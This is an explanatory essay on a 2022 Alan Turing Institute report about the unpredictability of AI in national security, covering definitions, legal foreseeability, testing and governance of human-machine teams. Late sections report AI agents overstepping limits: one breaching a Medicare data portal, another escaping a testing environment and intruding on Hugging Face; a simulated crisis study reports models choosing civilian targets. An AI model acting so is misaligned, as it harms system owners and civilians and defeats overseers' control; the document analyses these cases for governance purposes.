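# The 2022 Alan Turing Institute report on the predictability of AI in national security

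## The report and its definition of predictability

*Artificial Intelligence for National Security: The Predictability Problem* is a research report about AI systems whose behaviour their users cannot foresee, and about the rules that should govern such systems in national security. Mariarosaria Taddeo, Marta Ziosi, Andreas Tsamados, Luca Gilli and Shalini Kurapati wrote it for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), which published it in September 2022. CETaS is a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its stated mission is to inform British security policy through research on emerging technology (CETaS, *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, 2023).

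Taddeo is a philosopher and Professor of Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies at the Oxford Internet Institute. From 2021 to 2025 she was also Ethics Fellow at the Turing, a post funded by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

The report starts from the technical claim that unforeseen outcomes remain possible even when nobody can find a fault in the system. It ends with policy, namely governance that addresses human-machine teams (people and an AI system working together on a task) and a risk assessment based on ALARP, the British rule that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Both parts depend on the meaning of "predictability", which was not settled in defence debates at the time. When the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research announced a study of military AI by Arthur Holland Michel in *Mystery Machines* (2020), it saw "significant ambiguity"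 about what makes an intelligent system predictable, and little clarity about how to measure or enforce a threshold.

### Behaviour that comes from data

In machine learning, developers pick a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, give it examples (such as aerial photographs labelled "vehicle" or "no vehicle"), and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the function's outputs match the labels. They then test it on examples they held back, and deploy it if it does well. Once deployed, it returns an answer for every photograph it receives, including kinds that none of the examples resembled. In ordinary software a programmer would have written the rules, but here the answer for an unfamiliar kind of photograph depends on how the function happens to extend the pattern it fitted.

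*Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022), a study of the burden of proof when AI causes harm, identifies unrepresentative data as a main cause of unpredictability. If the true pattern is complex and the training examples cover it poorly, the function the system learns may fit a different pattern and return "totally unpredictable values". The study says this applies both to "frozen" systems, which stopped learning before deployment, and to systems that keep learning in use. Freezing a system prevents further learning from changing its behaviour, but the operator may still not know how it will behave.

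### What the definition covers

Taddeo and colleagues define predictability as "the degree to which one can answer" the question of how an AI system is going to behave. They call the risks that arise when people cannot answer it well the predictability problem. The test applies at the time of deployment. Explaining afterwards how a system's workings produced a result does not show that anyone could have foreseen it.

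The definition also covers correct outcomes, which is less intuitive. In a hypothetical case, customs officers use a system that ranks shipping containers by their resemblance to past smuggling cases. A new exporter in a small port happens to pack its goods the way smugglers used to, and within a week the officers are opening nearly everything the port ships. The resemblance scores are right, but nobody foresaw or wanted the result. Taddeo and colleagues call such outcomes "formally correct (but unwanted)", and a count of the system's errors would not include them.

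Predictability is easy to confuse with accuracy, explainability, robustness and determinism. Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. It cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random at the same rate, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Explainability concerns the reasons for an output, usually after the fact, whereas predictability concerns what one can say beforehand. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change, and a system that lacks it can still be predictable if its users know which conditions make it fail. Determinism means that the same input always gives the same output, which is of limited help at deployment, when nobody has yet seen the inputs.

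### Two invented classifiers

A second invented example shows that a less accurate system can be more predictable. Two systems look for vehicles in aerial images, one in ten of which comes from a night flight. System A is right 95% of the time and is equally likely to make a mistake on any image, day or night. System B is right 90% of the time because it gets every daylight image right and every night image wrong.

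B is less accurate but more predictable. An operator who knows B's weakness can send the 100 night images to a human analyst and accept the other 900 without error. A's operator can't do this because no image looks riskier than any other, so analysts would have to recheck all 1,000 to catch the 50 mistakes. B isn't the better purchase in general, because a unit that works mostly at night would have no use for it. If winter raises the share of night images to 40%, B's accuracy drops to 60%, but an operator who knows its weakness can foresee its mistakes as well as before.

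The comparison depends on the operator being "informed". An operator who doesn't know about the link with night flying sees only that B fails one time in ten, and so B looks worse than A on every count. In a real system, errors that look scattered may also follow a pattern that nobody has found yet.

### A formal account

*Predictable artificial intelligence*, by Zhou, Casares and colleagues, expresses this dependence on the forecaster mathematically. The paper appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in January 2026, more than two years after its first version, and cites the Taddeo report to support the claim that current AI systems are largely unpredictable for humans.

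Zhou and colleagues, however, define predictability differently from the report, as the extent to which one can anticipate "key validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as correctness or safety. Passengers in a self-driving car, for example, need to know whether it will get them there safely, but they don't need a forecast of every turn of the wheel. Zhou and colleagues consider forecasting the full behaviour impractical and sometimes undesirable, since people use AI partly to get outputs they could not have produced themselves. Some uncertainty is irreducible, such as whether another driver will swerve, and some comes from limited information and shrinks as the forecaster learns more. They argue that a coarse outcome like safe arrival probably carries less irreducible uncertainty than the car's complete behaviour.

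The formula needs a few symbols. For a task instance *i* (one journey, one image), a system *s* and a user *u*, let *V* be the validity of the outcome, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure. A predictor *p̂* assigns probabilities to the values of *V*. Unpredictability *Q* is the smallest average loss that any available predictor can reach:

Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ], with the minimum taken over all p̂ in F

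Here *v* is the outcome that occurs, E is the average over the cases the system will meet, and F is the family of predictors that one can build within a given budget. *S* is a scoring rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probabilities they believe. A common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where 0 is perfect.

The best possible forecast for system A is a 95% chance of success on every image, which gives a loss of 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95² = 0.0475. For system B, a forecaster who knows about the night images predicts 100% for day images and 0% for night images, which gives a loss of 0. A forecaster who doesn't know about them can do no better than predict 90% for every image, which gives a loss of 0.09, nearly twice A's.

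A system's predictability therefore depends on the family of predictors being considered. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with six imaginary self-driving cars, each with the same expected validity, 62.5%. For two of the cars, a single feature, either how winding the road is or how thick the fog is, is enough for a good forecast. Two more require both features, and no simple model using these features can forecast the last two well. They add that finding a perfect predictor would be intractable in practice even if everything in the setting were deterministic.

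The forecaster can be a person, the AI system itself, or a separate model called an "assessor" that learns from records of past successes and failures. Ordinary people forecast poorly. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux that Zhou and colleagues describe, one mistake on a question that participants thought easy made them distrust the AI, and one success on a hard question made them trust it too much. The participants' forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.25, which is what a person would get by answering "50%" every time, compared with 0.15 for a calibrated predictor.

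On a data-formatting task, four versions of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, predicted their own success slightly better than an assessor did. But a model has to run before it produces an estimate, whereas the assessor needs only a description of the task and the model. The experimenters avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers by refusing tasks that the assessor gave less than a 1% chance of success.

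The time horizon can also vary. In the extended version of the formula, the predictor has the whole history up to time *t* and forecasts validity at *t + h*, where *h* can be zero or span a long run of interactions. Zhou and colleagues include both forecasts about models that nobody has built yet and filters that judge an output after the system has produced it but before anyone uses it. The report's definition covers only what people could foresee at deployment. A system might be unpredictable under that definition because nobody yet knows its weak spots, and still become predictable case by case as an assessor learns from its record.

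An imperfect system can thus be what Zhou and colleagues call "predictably valid". Such a system may fail often, as long as one can say precisely and reliably where it works. Computer science has traditionally aimed for systems that are provably correct on every input, and machine learning for systems that are probably correct on average. The region where a predictably valid system works, its validity envelope, is the largest set of conditions in which expected validity stays above a chosen level and the predictor's loss stays below another. If an operator requires 99% validity, B's envelope is daylight, which covers 90% of the images, and A has no envelope.

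In the Animal-AI Olympics, a contest where AI agents competed on navigation tasks, the entry Sparklemotion was more accurate than Juohmaru but much less predictable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a comparison on both qualities could favour Juohmaru. Predictability alone is not enough. They give the example of a program that always sends consumer complaints to a wrong department, which is perfectly predictable but useless. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark that adapts the same definition to language models, therefore scores a model and an assessor as a pair, by the share of prompts one must reject to keep errors under a given limit.

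### What the formula can measure

The report's definition leaves more open than the formula does. "The degree to which one can answer" implies a scale but gives no unit, and it doesn't specify who "one" is, what that person knows, or how detailed an answer has to be. Anyone using the formula has to decide all of this first. A buyer can then compare the resulting number across systems or across forecasters, since the same system can have one score for a trained analyst and another for a novice.

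Those choices matter because researchers still use the word for different quantities. Rabanser and colleagues, who test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools), use "predictability" for the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success, and *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) uses the word in the same sense. On that measure, the ranking of the two invented classifiers can reverse. Suppose A reports 95% confidence on every image and B reports 100%. The score is one minus the average squared error, so A gets 0.9525 and B gets 0.90, although an informed operator can foresee every one of B's mistakes. Military writing has stayed closer to Taddeo and colleagues' definition. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), on language models in military decisions, takes the term "predictability problem" from them and applies it to models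 whose behavior is hard to anticipate after deployment even when they function as designed.

The formal account is weakest on outcomes that are correct but unwanted, which the report's definition also covers, because someone has to choose *V* in advance. In the customs example, an assessor that had learned to forecast whether the resemblance scores were right would have correctly forecast success while the port's trade stopped. Zhou and colleagues allow *V* to combine all the benefits and drawbacks that people care about, but it can't include a harm that nobody thought of at deployment. Many of the outcomes that worry Taddeo and colleagues are likely to be of that kind. The average in the formula has a similar limit, because a loss calculated on test images holds in the field only as long as the images there resemble the test images.

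## Whether AI behaviour can be foreseen: the argument, the tests and the incidents

Taddeo and colleagues give two reasons for the predictability problem. First, the process of designing, developing and deploying AI is so complex that nobody can account for every source of error or every behaviour that might emerge. Second, even a system with no detectable fault may, once in use, produce outcomes that are formally correct but unwanted, which their definition of the problem covers.

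The second step matters more, because a reader could answer the first by asking for better engineering. It is also easier to dispute. In the customs example, accurate smuggling scores led officers to open nearly everything from one port. A reviewer could call the lack of a limit on searches a design error, which would put the case under the first step. Almost any unwanted outcome can be reclassified this way, because someone can always write a rule afterwards that would have prevented it. But the report's test applies at deployment, so a rule that someone thinks of only later is not an objection. Settling the dispute therefore requires evidence of how much careful people could have noticed in time.

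### Technical causes

Gaps in the training data are the best understood cause. In *Liability regimes in the age of AI*, David Fernández Llorca and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre explain that developers find these gaps hard to close because the number of examples needed to cover a problem grows exponentially with the number of input variables. Suppose how a vehicle looks in an aerial photograph depends on six conditions, such as altitude, haze and the angle of the sun, and each can take ten values. Photographing every combination once would take a million photographs, and a seventh condition would raise that to ten million.

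Even when the training data have good coverage, a model's behaviour can be hard to foresee because of overfitting. A function with enough adjustable numbers can match every training example, including chance variations, and still depart far from the true pattern between examples. Fernández Llorca and colleagues add that with either poor coverage or overfitting, a tiny change in the input can cause an abrupt change in the output. Attackers exploit this when they add invisible noise to an image.

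Conditions also change after deployment. Theoretical guarantees for learning algorithms assume that training cases and field cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, which is seldom fully true of real data. Image-recognition systems can fail on familiar objects under new lighting or against new backgrounds, because they learn associations that may hold only in the circumstances that produced them. *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Sunayana Rane's legal article on who can anticipate harm from AI, describes a classifier that seemed to recognise wolves remarkably well but had learned to recognise snow.

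Interactions with other systems and users can also make AI behaviour hard to foresee. According to the UK government's *Concept information note 4* (2024), on decisions by human-machine teams, AI agents continue to show novel behaviours when they interact with the world and with each other, and these can be impossible to predict even for users with access to the source code. This can happen without a fault in any component. In a hypothetical example, two surveillance drones are each instructed to follow the nearest aircraft, and each passes its tests alone. In an otherwise empty sky, they follow each other in circles until their batteries run down.

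Language models also add some randomness. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* traces part of it to low-level numerical noise, which the network amplifies until the output changes. This is a smaller obstacle than it looks, because a tester can run the same prompt a hundred times and measure the spread. However, repeating a prompt does not show how the model handles prompts that nobody has tried.

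Researchers can predict these models' training loss very well. This measure of how badly a model predicts text falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters. *Lessons from complex systems science for AI governance* contrasts this with the abilities that models gain in practice, which remain hard to predict and can appear suddenly. GPT-3 was structured like earlier models but larger, and it turned out to be able to learn new tasks from a few demonstrations. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a lack of intelligibility. A neural network consists entirely of mathematics and code, which are not hidden as nature's laws are, but researchers mostly find out what it does by running it.

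### The people around the system

Taddeo and colleagues also treat the problem as socio-technical, involving people and organisations as well as software. One part of it is that people predict machines poorly, as Dreyfuss and Raux found. Kandul et al. (2023) asked participants to guess whether a spaceship piloted by a human or an AI would land successfully. The participants predicted the AI's performance less well than the humans', underestimated this difference, and sometimes overrated their own skill at predicting. An operator who made the same mistakes would see no reason to ask for help, although one simulated game can't establish how well an officer would predict a system he or she has used for years.

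Rane's explanation is that people anticipate one another by drawing on a shared biology and upbringing. In humans, fluent language usually goes with good sense, so people overestimate the good sense of a fluent model. A human in charge of a vending machine would not fill it with tungsten cubes, as Anthropic's model Claude did. Working in a team with a machine doesn't necessarily make people better at anticipating it. In an experiment by Lyons, Hamdan and Vo that Rane cites, people whose robot teammate did something unexpected tended to hold the robot more accountable and themselves less. People in such a team may not see anticipating the machine as part of their job.

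Developers are better placed to foresee how a system will behave, because they have the computing power to test it at length and the experience to expect oddities. But Rane argues that they have little incentive to investigate thoroughly or to publish what they find. If that is right, someone can foresee much of AI behaviour, but often not the person who has to rely on the forecast. This fits the account by Zhou and colleagues, in which predictability depends on the forecaster.

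### When a system is too unpredictable to use

If both steps of the argument are sound, every AI system has some possible outcomes that nobody can foresee at deployment. It doesn't follow that any particular system is too unpredictable to use, because this is equally true of harmless and dangerous systems. It is also true of the staff officers or older software that a commander who rejects an AI system has to fall back on. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that software with fixed rules can also generalise badly if it is poorly designed, and that bias is an intrinsic feature of human decisions.

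Judging a particular system also requires knowing how often surprises occur, how much harm they do, whether anyone can stop or undo them, and how the alternative compares. A translation tool that garbles one sentence in a thousand, with no pattern to the errors, may be tolerable for sorting foreign newspapers but not for relaying a ceasefire offer. The report's two-step argument shows that surprises are possible but doesn't establish how often they occur. Taddeo and colleagues don't claim that it does, and they propose a risk assessment with less tolerance for risk where decisions have more impact. Their argument does rule out the common inference that if no errors have been found, nothing unexpected will happen.

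### Stronger claims from theory

*Unpredictability of AI* (2019) defends what it calls Vinge's Principle, that a lower intelligence cannot accurately predict all the decisions of a higher one. As a rough rule, the surprise grows with the gap in intelligence. The paper accepts that one can still learn to predict the overall outcome with some statistical certainty. For example, a chess beginner playing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict losing. The overall outcome is often what matters to a security agency, so useful forecasts are possible even if the principle holds without exception. The principle also doesn't explain surprises from simple systems, such as one that ranks containers.

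Roli, Succi and Kauffman (2026), in *Artificial intelligence*, distinguish the unpredictable from what they call the "unprestatable". The roll of a die is unpredictable, but one can list the possible results beforehand. Nobody can write such a list for an unprestatable process, because the space of possibilities itself changes unpredictably. They give the evolution of the biosphere as a prominent example and find the same quality in human art. Their concept is stronger than the one Taddeo and colleagues use, but they maintain that it does not apply to current AI systems, which they consider unpredictable to some extent.

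A list of possible outputs offers little reassurance to someone planning for failures, because it can be too long to prepare for every entry. If a language model builds its answers from 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10^47 possible answers that are ten fragments long. The output is also seldom what people need to foresee. Everyone knew that the customs system could only produce scores, but they were surprised by what happened to the port's trade.

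*Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) gives a reason to expect such omissions. Any large-scale description of a system suits a particular task and context, and one that predicts a quantity well may become inadequate when the context changes. So Roli and colleagues could be right about the software even if the society using it produces possibilities that no one could have listed.

### Foreseeable in kind

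Courts have long had to decide what a person should have foreseen, and they don't require the person to have foreseen every detail. Rane cites Fowler Harper, a legal scholar who in 1931 described foresight in terms of the probability that conduct will result in harm. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce issued a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. An earlier draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous". The law firm CMS explains in *UKJT consultation* that this phrase was shorthand for several features, including an unpredictable relationship between input and output. The drafters still saw "no conceptual reason" why negligence law could not apply to harm from AI, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

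Both positions are defensible because the legal test concerns kinds of act. Someone who puts delivery robots on pavements can't foresee that one of them will knock down a particular cyclist on a particular day, but can certainly foresee collisions. *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more a system can do without human input, and that liability is highly likely unless the kind of act that caused the harm was unforeseeable. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) lists three factors that bear on the test: the system's capabilities and limits, its autonomy, and the supervision it receives.

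The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft legal statement acknowledged that AI can find unexpected ways to reach an objective, and that a reasonable programmer might have found it hard to predict how the system would fail, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement*. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* reports that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harms. The taskforce's statement does not bind any court, although English judges have adopted earlier ones on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

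The weak point in this reply is the word "kind". Everything is foreseeable if the kind is described as loosely as "the system did something unexpected", and nothing is if the description is detailed enough. A sensible level of detail is one at which somebody could have taken a precaution. Someone who foresaw that "the robot may hit people" could have set a speed limit, but "the robot may surprise us" is too vague to act on.

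Foreseeability in law also serves a different purpose from the report's definition, because it helps a court decide who should pay. In litigation over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, which Rane describes, the company argued that the driver should have been paying attention and stepped in, but the jury was not convinced. Its verdict allocates responsibility but doesn't make the next failure easier to forecast. Mishcon de Reya explain that a hospital that owes patients a duty it cannot delegate is likely to be liable for harm from AI even if it was not negligent in allowing its use. They also pass on the taskforce's warning that professionals could be liable for *not* using AI where a competent colleague would have, so refusing an unpredictable system can carry legal risk too.

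### A simulated crisis

Experiments can supply some of the rates that the argument lacks. For *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute had language models act as nations in a simulated military crisis, choosing actions from a fixed list over many turns. The 90 simulations covered three geographic regions and used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. The US military was already piloting such models for planning, including in its Thunderforge programme, which aims to use them to draft operations plans.

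Drinkall used four measures. The Civilian Target Rate is how often the models chose civilian targets, and the Dual-use Target Rate is how often they chose targets with both civilian and military uses. The other two are the mean and the maximum of a "Simulated Non-combatant Casualty Value", a proxy for harm to civilians.

All three models violated the principle of distinction, the rule in the law of war that forbids attacks on civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation and had a mean casualty score of 28.4, compared with 0.90 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. The mean casualty score rose from 16.5 in the early turns of a crisis to 27.7 in the late ones.

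Drinkall calls this behaviour unpredictable, which was true before the experiment. A planning officer would have had little reason to expect LLaMA to choose civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini, or to expect tolerance of harm to grow with each phase of a crisis. But both patterns are regular, so an officer who knows the results can use them to forecast the models' behaviour.

Variation between runs matters more for predictability, and averages don't show it. A mean of 0.90 civilian strikes could come from one strike in nine simulations out of ten, or from nine strikes in one simulation out of ten and none in the rest. An officer could plan for the first pattern far more easily. If the 90 simulations were split equally, each model had 30, or ten in each region. That is probably enough to detect a gap as wide as the one between LLaMA and Gemini, but it is a small sample for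 estimating rare extremes.

Drinkall is cautious about generalising from the results. Strategic decisions rarely have a single right answer, and the study does not claim to predict how proprietary systems adapted for military use would behave. The models also controlled the simulated nations directly, whereas Thunderforge has human oversight built in, so an officer could still reject a bad suggestion. Newer models have since overtaken all three. The results are therefore best read as evidence that off-the-shelf models can differ greatly in ways their users would not guess.

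The study proposes standardised testing before deployment. Drinkall argues that without a rigorous understanding of failure modes, nobody can determine which military uses, if any, language models are suited to. The experiment supports this, since it revealed two previously unknown tendencies. But as the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency explains in *Safeguarded AI*, tests can give good grounds for believing that a safety problem exists but little evidence that none does. Like Zhou and colleagues' formula, tests also leave out any harm that nobody thought to score. Thorough evaluation can make AI behaviour more predictable, especially for harms that people already suspect, but it can't rule out others.

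### Unforeseen or unforeseeable

Unlike simulations, incidents happen in real conditions, but each is a single case, and outsiders learn only what the parties disclose. It is also easy to mistake an incident that nobody foresaw for one that nobody could have foreseen. Rane mentions the Uber self-driving car that hit a pedestrian because the system had no concept of jaywalking. The designers had evidently not provided for jaywalking, but people do it every day, and anyone asked beforehand could have named the risk.

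A more recent case is harder to judge. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported that November that the government did not learn of the breach until September (*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

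Probably nobody could have predicted that this agent would get into this portal, but the kind of act was easier to foresee. The prediction that an agent may enter a computer system without permission is specific enough to suggest precautions, such as restricting what the agent can reach and watching what it does. The taskforce's draft, out for consultation in January, had already noted the broader tendency of AI to find unexpected routes to an objective.

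A second incident is a closer comparison. OpenAI reportedly disclosed in July, at almost the same time as the taskforce's final statement, that an agent had escaped a controlled testing environment and intruded on Hugging Face, an AI platform, without direct human instruction. *AI liability enters the real world*, by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, calls the incident unprecedented. The disclosure came after the Medicare breach, so it can't show what outsiders should have expected in June. But developers who have deployed similar agents since July can't call this kind of act unforeseeable.

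Whether OpenAI itself could have foreseen the breach depends on what its own tests and records had shown before June. If Rane is right about developers, OpenAI was best placed to know. Based on the public evidence, nobody seems to have foreseen the details, but a breach of this kind was probably foreseeable. The breach is weaker evidence for the second step of the report's argument, which is about formally correct outcomes, because most people would call an agent that breaks into a health portal faulty, whatever its task.

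The delay until September is a separate matter from the breach. Either OpenAI knew in June and did not tell the government, or its monitoring failed and it found out only in September. Either way, OpenAI could have handled the breach better without having foreseen it.

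## The policy review and the eight recommendations

Taddeo and colleagues also reviewed UK, EU and US policy to see whether and how it addressed the predictability problem. The British policy included the Defence AI Strategy, which the Ministry of Defence published in June 2022, three months before the report, together with a policy on "ambitious, safe and responsible" use of AI. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) describes how that government unit helped develop the policy's ethical principles. In the United States, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had warned in *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* that people trust machines too much in some contexts and too little in others. It also considered the performance of human-AI teams hard to measure.

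Taddeo and colleagues conclude that fully accounting for the risks requires additional policy, guidance and training, so they evidently thought the existing documents insufficient.

A review of policy documents can miss existing practices and rules. A squadron may train its analysts on a system's weaknesses without a policy requiring it, and an intelligence agency may have secret rules. A policy may also promise more than the organisation delivers. In December 2023 a House of Lords committee reported on AI in weapon systems after a ten-month investigation. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023), from a group that had repeatedly raised similar concerns, quotes the committee's finding that the ministry's "ambitious, safe, responsible" aspiration "has not lived up to reality". The committee also had not yet found the transparency and openness to challenge that the ministry claimed, and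 a reader could not have learned of either finding from the June 2022 policy alone.

### The proposals

The report makes eight recommendations, and its abstract sets out these main proposals:

- Govern human-machine teams, and not only AI systems.
- Treat predictability as a problem with several dimensions, and agree shared standards and criteria for composing teams.
- Set standards and certification schemes that assess the predictability of AI systems, alongside the requirements for trustworthy AI.
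- Establish procedures for auditing human-machine teams.
- Take the predictability problem into account in the cost-benefit analyses and impact assessments behind a decision to use such a team, including possible effects on human rights and democratic values and the risk of unintended consequences.
- Adapt the ALARP principle into a risk assessment.
- Provide additional policy, guidance and training.

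Most of these proposals concern people and institutions rather than better software. Taddeo gave a reason in published evidence to the House of Lords, saying that the predictability issues are "intrinsic to the technology itself" and that better knowledge of the systems will not overcome them. People need to know the technology's limits instead. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* cites the report for the apparently more hopeful view that thorough evaluation can reduce the problem. Both views can be true, since an evaluation may show operators where a system fails without stopping it from failing.

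Certifying predictability is harder than certifying accuracy, because predictability depends on the operator. A certificate that called system B, the hypothetical classifier that fails only on night images, predictable would be true only for units that knew about this weakness. The certificate would therefore have to specify what operators must know, so it would partly certify the team. An auditor could test that knowledge by asking the operators to forecast B's success on a sample of images and scoring their forecasts.

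Including predictability in a cost-benefit analysis can change which system is worth buying. System A is the more accurate of the two invented classifiers, but its errors are scattered, so an analyst has to recheck all 1,000 images to catch them. At three minutes an image, that takes 50 hours, compared with five hours to recheck B's 100 night images. Taddeo and colleagues also mention human rights and unintended consequences, presumably because analysts' time isn't the only thing that matters. In the customs example, the surprise harmed the port's exporters most, and they had no say in whether the officers used the system.

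### What testing the software misses

Suppose an analyst working alone classifies 95% of images correctly, day or night, and system B processes 1,000 images. An analyst who knows B's weakness rechecks only the night images and makes 5 mistakes. An analyst who no longer trusts B after its failures at night classifies every image by hand and makes 50 mistakes. An analyst who accepts all of B's results leaves its 100 mistakes uncorrected. A test of the software alone would give the same score of 90% in all three cases.

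A real example is the US Patriot missile system, which has a history of firing on friendly forces and detecting "ghost targets". Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, report that the US Army admitted after an investigation that training standards were missing and procedures for autonomous operation were unclear. Operators also commonly lost awareness of what was in the air. Testing the software without its crew would not have found any of these problems. In *From Reliability to Fit*, C. Anthony Pfaff (2026) makes a similar argument about command, that armed forces should shift their attention from the reliability of models to their "cognitive fit" within human-machine teams.

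One drawback of governing teams is that they change more often than software does. Analysts move to new posts and suppliers update their models, so a team that passes an audit in March may have changed by June. Assessing the team as a unit can also make it less clear who is responsible, because an organisation may find it easy to blame "the team" for a decision that a named officer should have stopped.

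*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) holds that almost any advanced system requires some training or familiarity, but that simple guidelines are enough where little is at stake. For systems used in war, it starts from teams of humans and animals and treats people as "handlers" who work with a system rather than as its users. The analogy helps with opaque systems, since a dog handler can't explain how the dog detects explosives but learns over months when it is likely to be wrong. The analogy works less well for a model that the supplier replaces overnight, because the handler's experience was with the old one.

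### Supervision and teaming

Tsamados and Taddeo's article with Luciano Floridi develops the 2022 report's emphasis on teams, but it is not independent support for that emphasis because Tsamados and Taddeo both worked on the report. The article compares two ways for people to stay in control of an AI system during deployment. Under supervisory control, a person plans the task, programs the machine, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the result. Engineers have long described this kind of control with a ten-level scale devised by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 5 the computer acts only if a human approves, and at level 10 it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell a human.

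Supervision tends to fail when the supervisor has had little to do. Tsamados and colleagues write that the operators in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447 could neither work out the cause of the failure nor resolve it. People who rarely intervene lose their skills and become less alert to warning signs. Organisations often respond to slow or clumsy interventions by automating more, which leaves operators with even less practice. A long run of good performance by the machine adds to the danger, because operators come to trust it over their own experience.

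A fixed division of tasks also stops working when conditions change unexpectedly. Operators who supervise a system tend to prioritise keeping it running over asking whether it should be running at all. To stop it and consider a legal problem, they have to set performance aside.

Tsamados and colleagues think that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, make supervision even harder. The models process data faster than a person can check it, and they are poor at detecting tasks they can't do. Their behaviour also varies, so an operator has no clear idea of what is normal and can't easily spot problems. Designers struggle to build a display that gives the operator enough information without being overwhelming. People who feel they have lost control may also feel less responsible for the outcome. Yet these models often need more human input than older automation,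 since someone has to write the prompts and verify the answers.

The article therefore favours teaming, in which people shape what the system does throughout a task as well as correcting its failures. *Human control of AI systems* gives four requirements, adapted from work on cooperative AI by Dafoe and colleagues. They are easier to see in a hypothetical case of an analyst who uses a language model to summarise intercepted messages:

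- Shared understanding: the analyst and the model work from the same account of who does what, for example that the model summarises messages but does not judge whether a source is honest.
- Communication: the model flags a dialect that it handles badly, and the analyst tells it when priorities change.
- Commitment: the model keeps to an agreed method for the length of an operation, so that any departure from it stands out as a possible fault or attack.
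- Conventions: after many operations, the team has learned that certain kinds of message always go straight to a person.

Teaming is meant to help people cope with unpredictable systems, but it works only if the systems are already somewhat predictable. Shared understanding includes knowing the boundaries within which each team member should behave predictably, and the article calls this arguably the most complicated requirement for foundation models, partly because they are unpredictable. Experience can help people anticipate a system's failures when those failures follow a pattern. An analyst who works with system B for a month will probably notice that it fails on night images, while a month with system A would teach the analyst only how often it fails.

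The evidence for teaming is also limited. O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 76 empirical studies and found that researchers had mostly used simulations and computer games in laboratories. In one set-up, a pilot, a navigator and a photographer operate a simulated drone to photograph waypoints. Most of the studies cover short tasks, so they can't show how a team develops over months or years. Realistic experiments with foundation models are expensive, and researchers lack clear measures of whether a team's behaviour complies with the law.

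The comparison is uneven because supervision has a record of real accidents, most of them involving older automation, whereas teaming has hardly been used in the field and so has had little chance to fail. The accidents are good evidence that passive monitoring is dangerous, but much weaker evidence that a team of the kind Tsamados and colleagues describe would have done better.

The report doesn't present teaming as a solution in every case. Some tasks may be too risky for an unpredictable system, even under human control. For others, such as creative work, an unreliable system may be acceptable. If the field moved to more explainable AI, supervision could become the main approach again.

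The article also uses "teaming" more narrowly than the 2022 report uses "human-machine team", to cover only arrangements in which people and machines can reassign tasks as conditions change. Customs officers with a fixed scoring tool are therefore a team only in the report's sense. The broader meaning is more useful for governance, because the officers' reaction to the scores was one of the things nobody foresaw.

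### Later British policy

Several British documents since 2022 resemble the report's proposals, but that doesn't show that the report influenced them. One is a concept note on human-machine decisions, which Jane Walker and Lucy Smeddle wrote for a Ministry of Defence project on the future of command and control. The UK government published the note in May 2024, and it does not cite the report. Walker and Smeddle warn that an "acceptable" machine decision may have collateral outcomes that humans find "unacceptable", which is close to the "formally correct (but unwanted)" outcomes that Taddeo and colleagues describe. They also call for continuous testing and oversight when human-machine teams use emerging techniques.

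Walker and Smeddle accept the use of AI more readily than Taddeo and colleagues do. They describe the growing use of human-machine teaming in decisions as "inevitable, necessary, and desirable", while the 2022 report treats it as a matter for cost-benefit analysis. Walker and Smeddle are less sure who should be held responsible for a failure, and they ask how far back in the development chain the blame would lie if a fully autonomous system caused a catastrophe.

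In November 2024 the ministry issued the directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* (2024) summarises its requirements. The ministry's AI must comply with national and international law and with five principles: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The directive also covers safety, security and assurance (gathering evidence that a system meets stated requirements).

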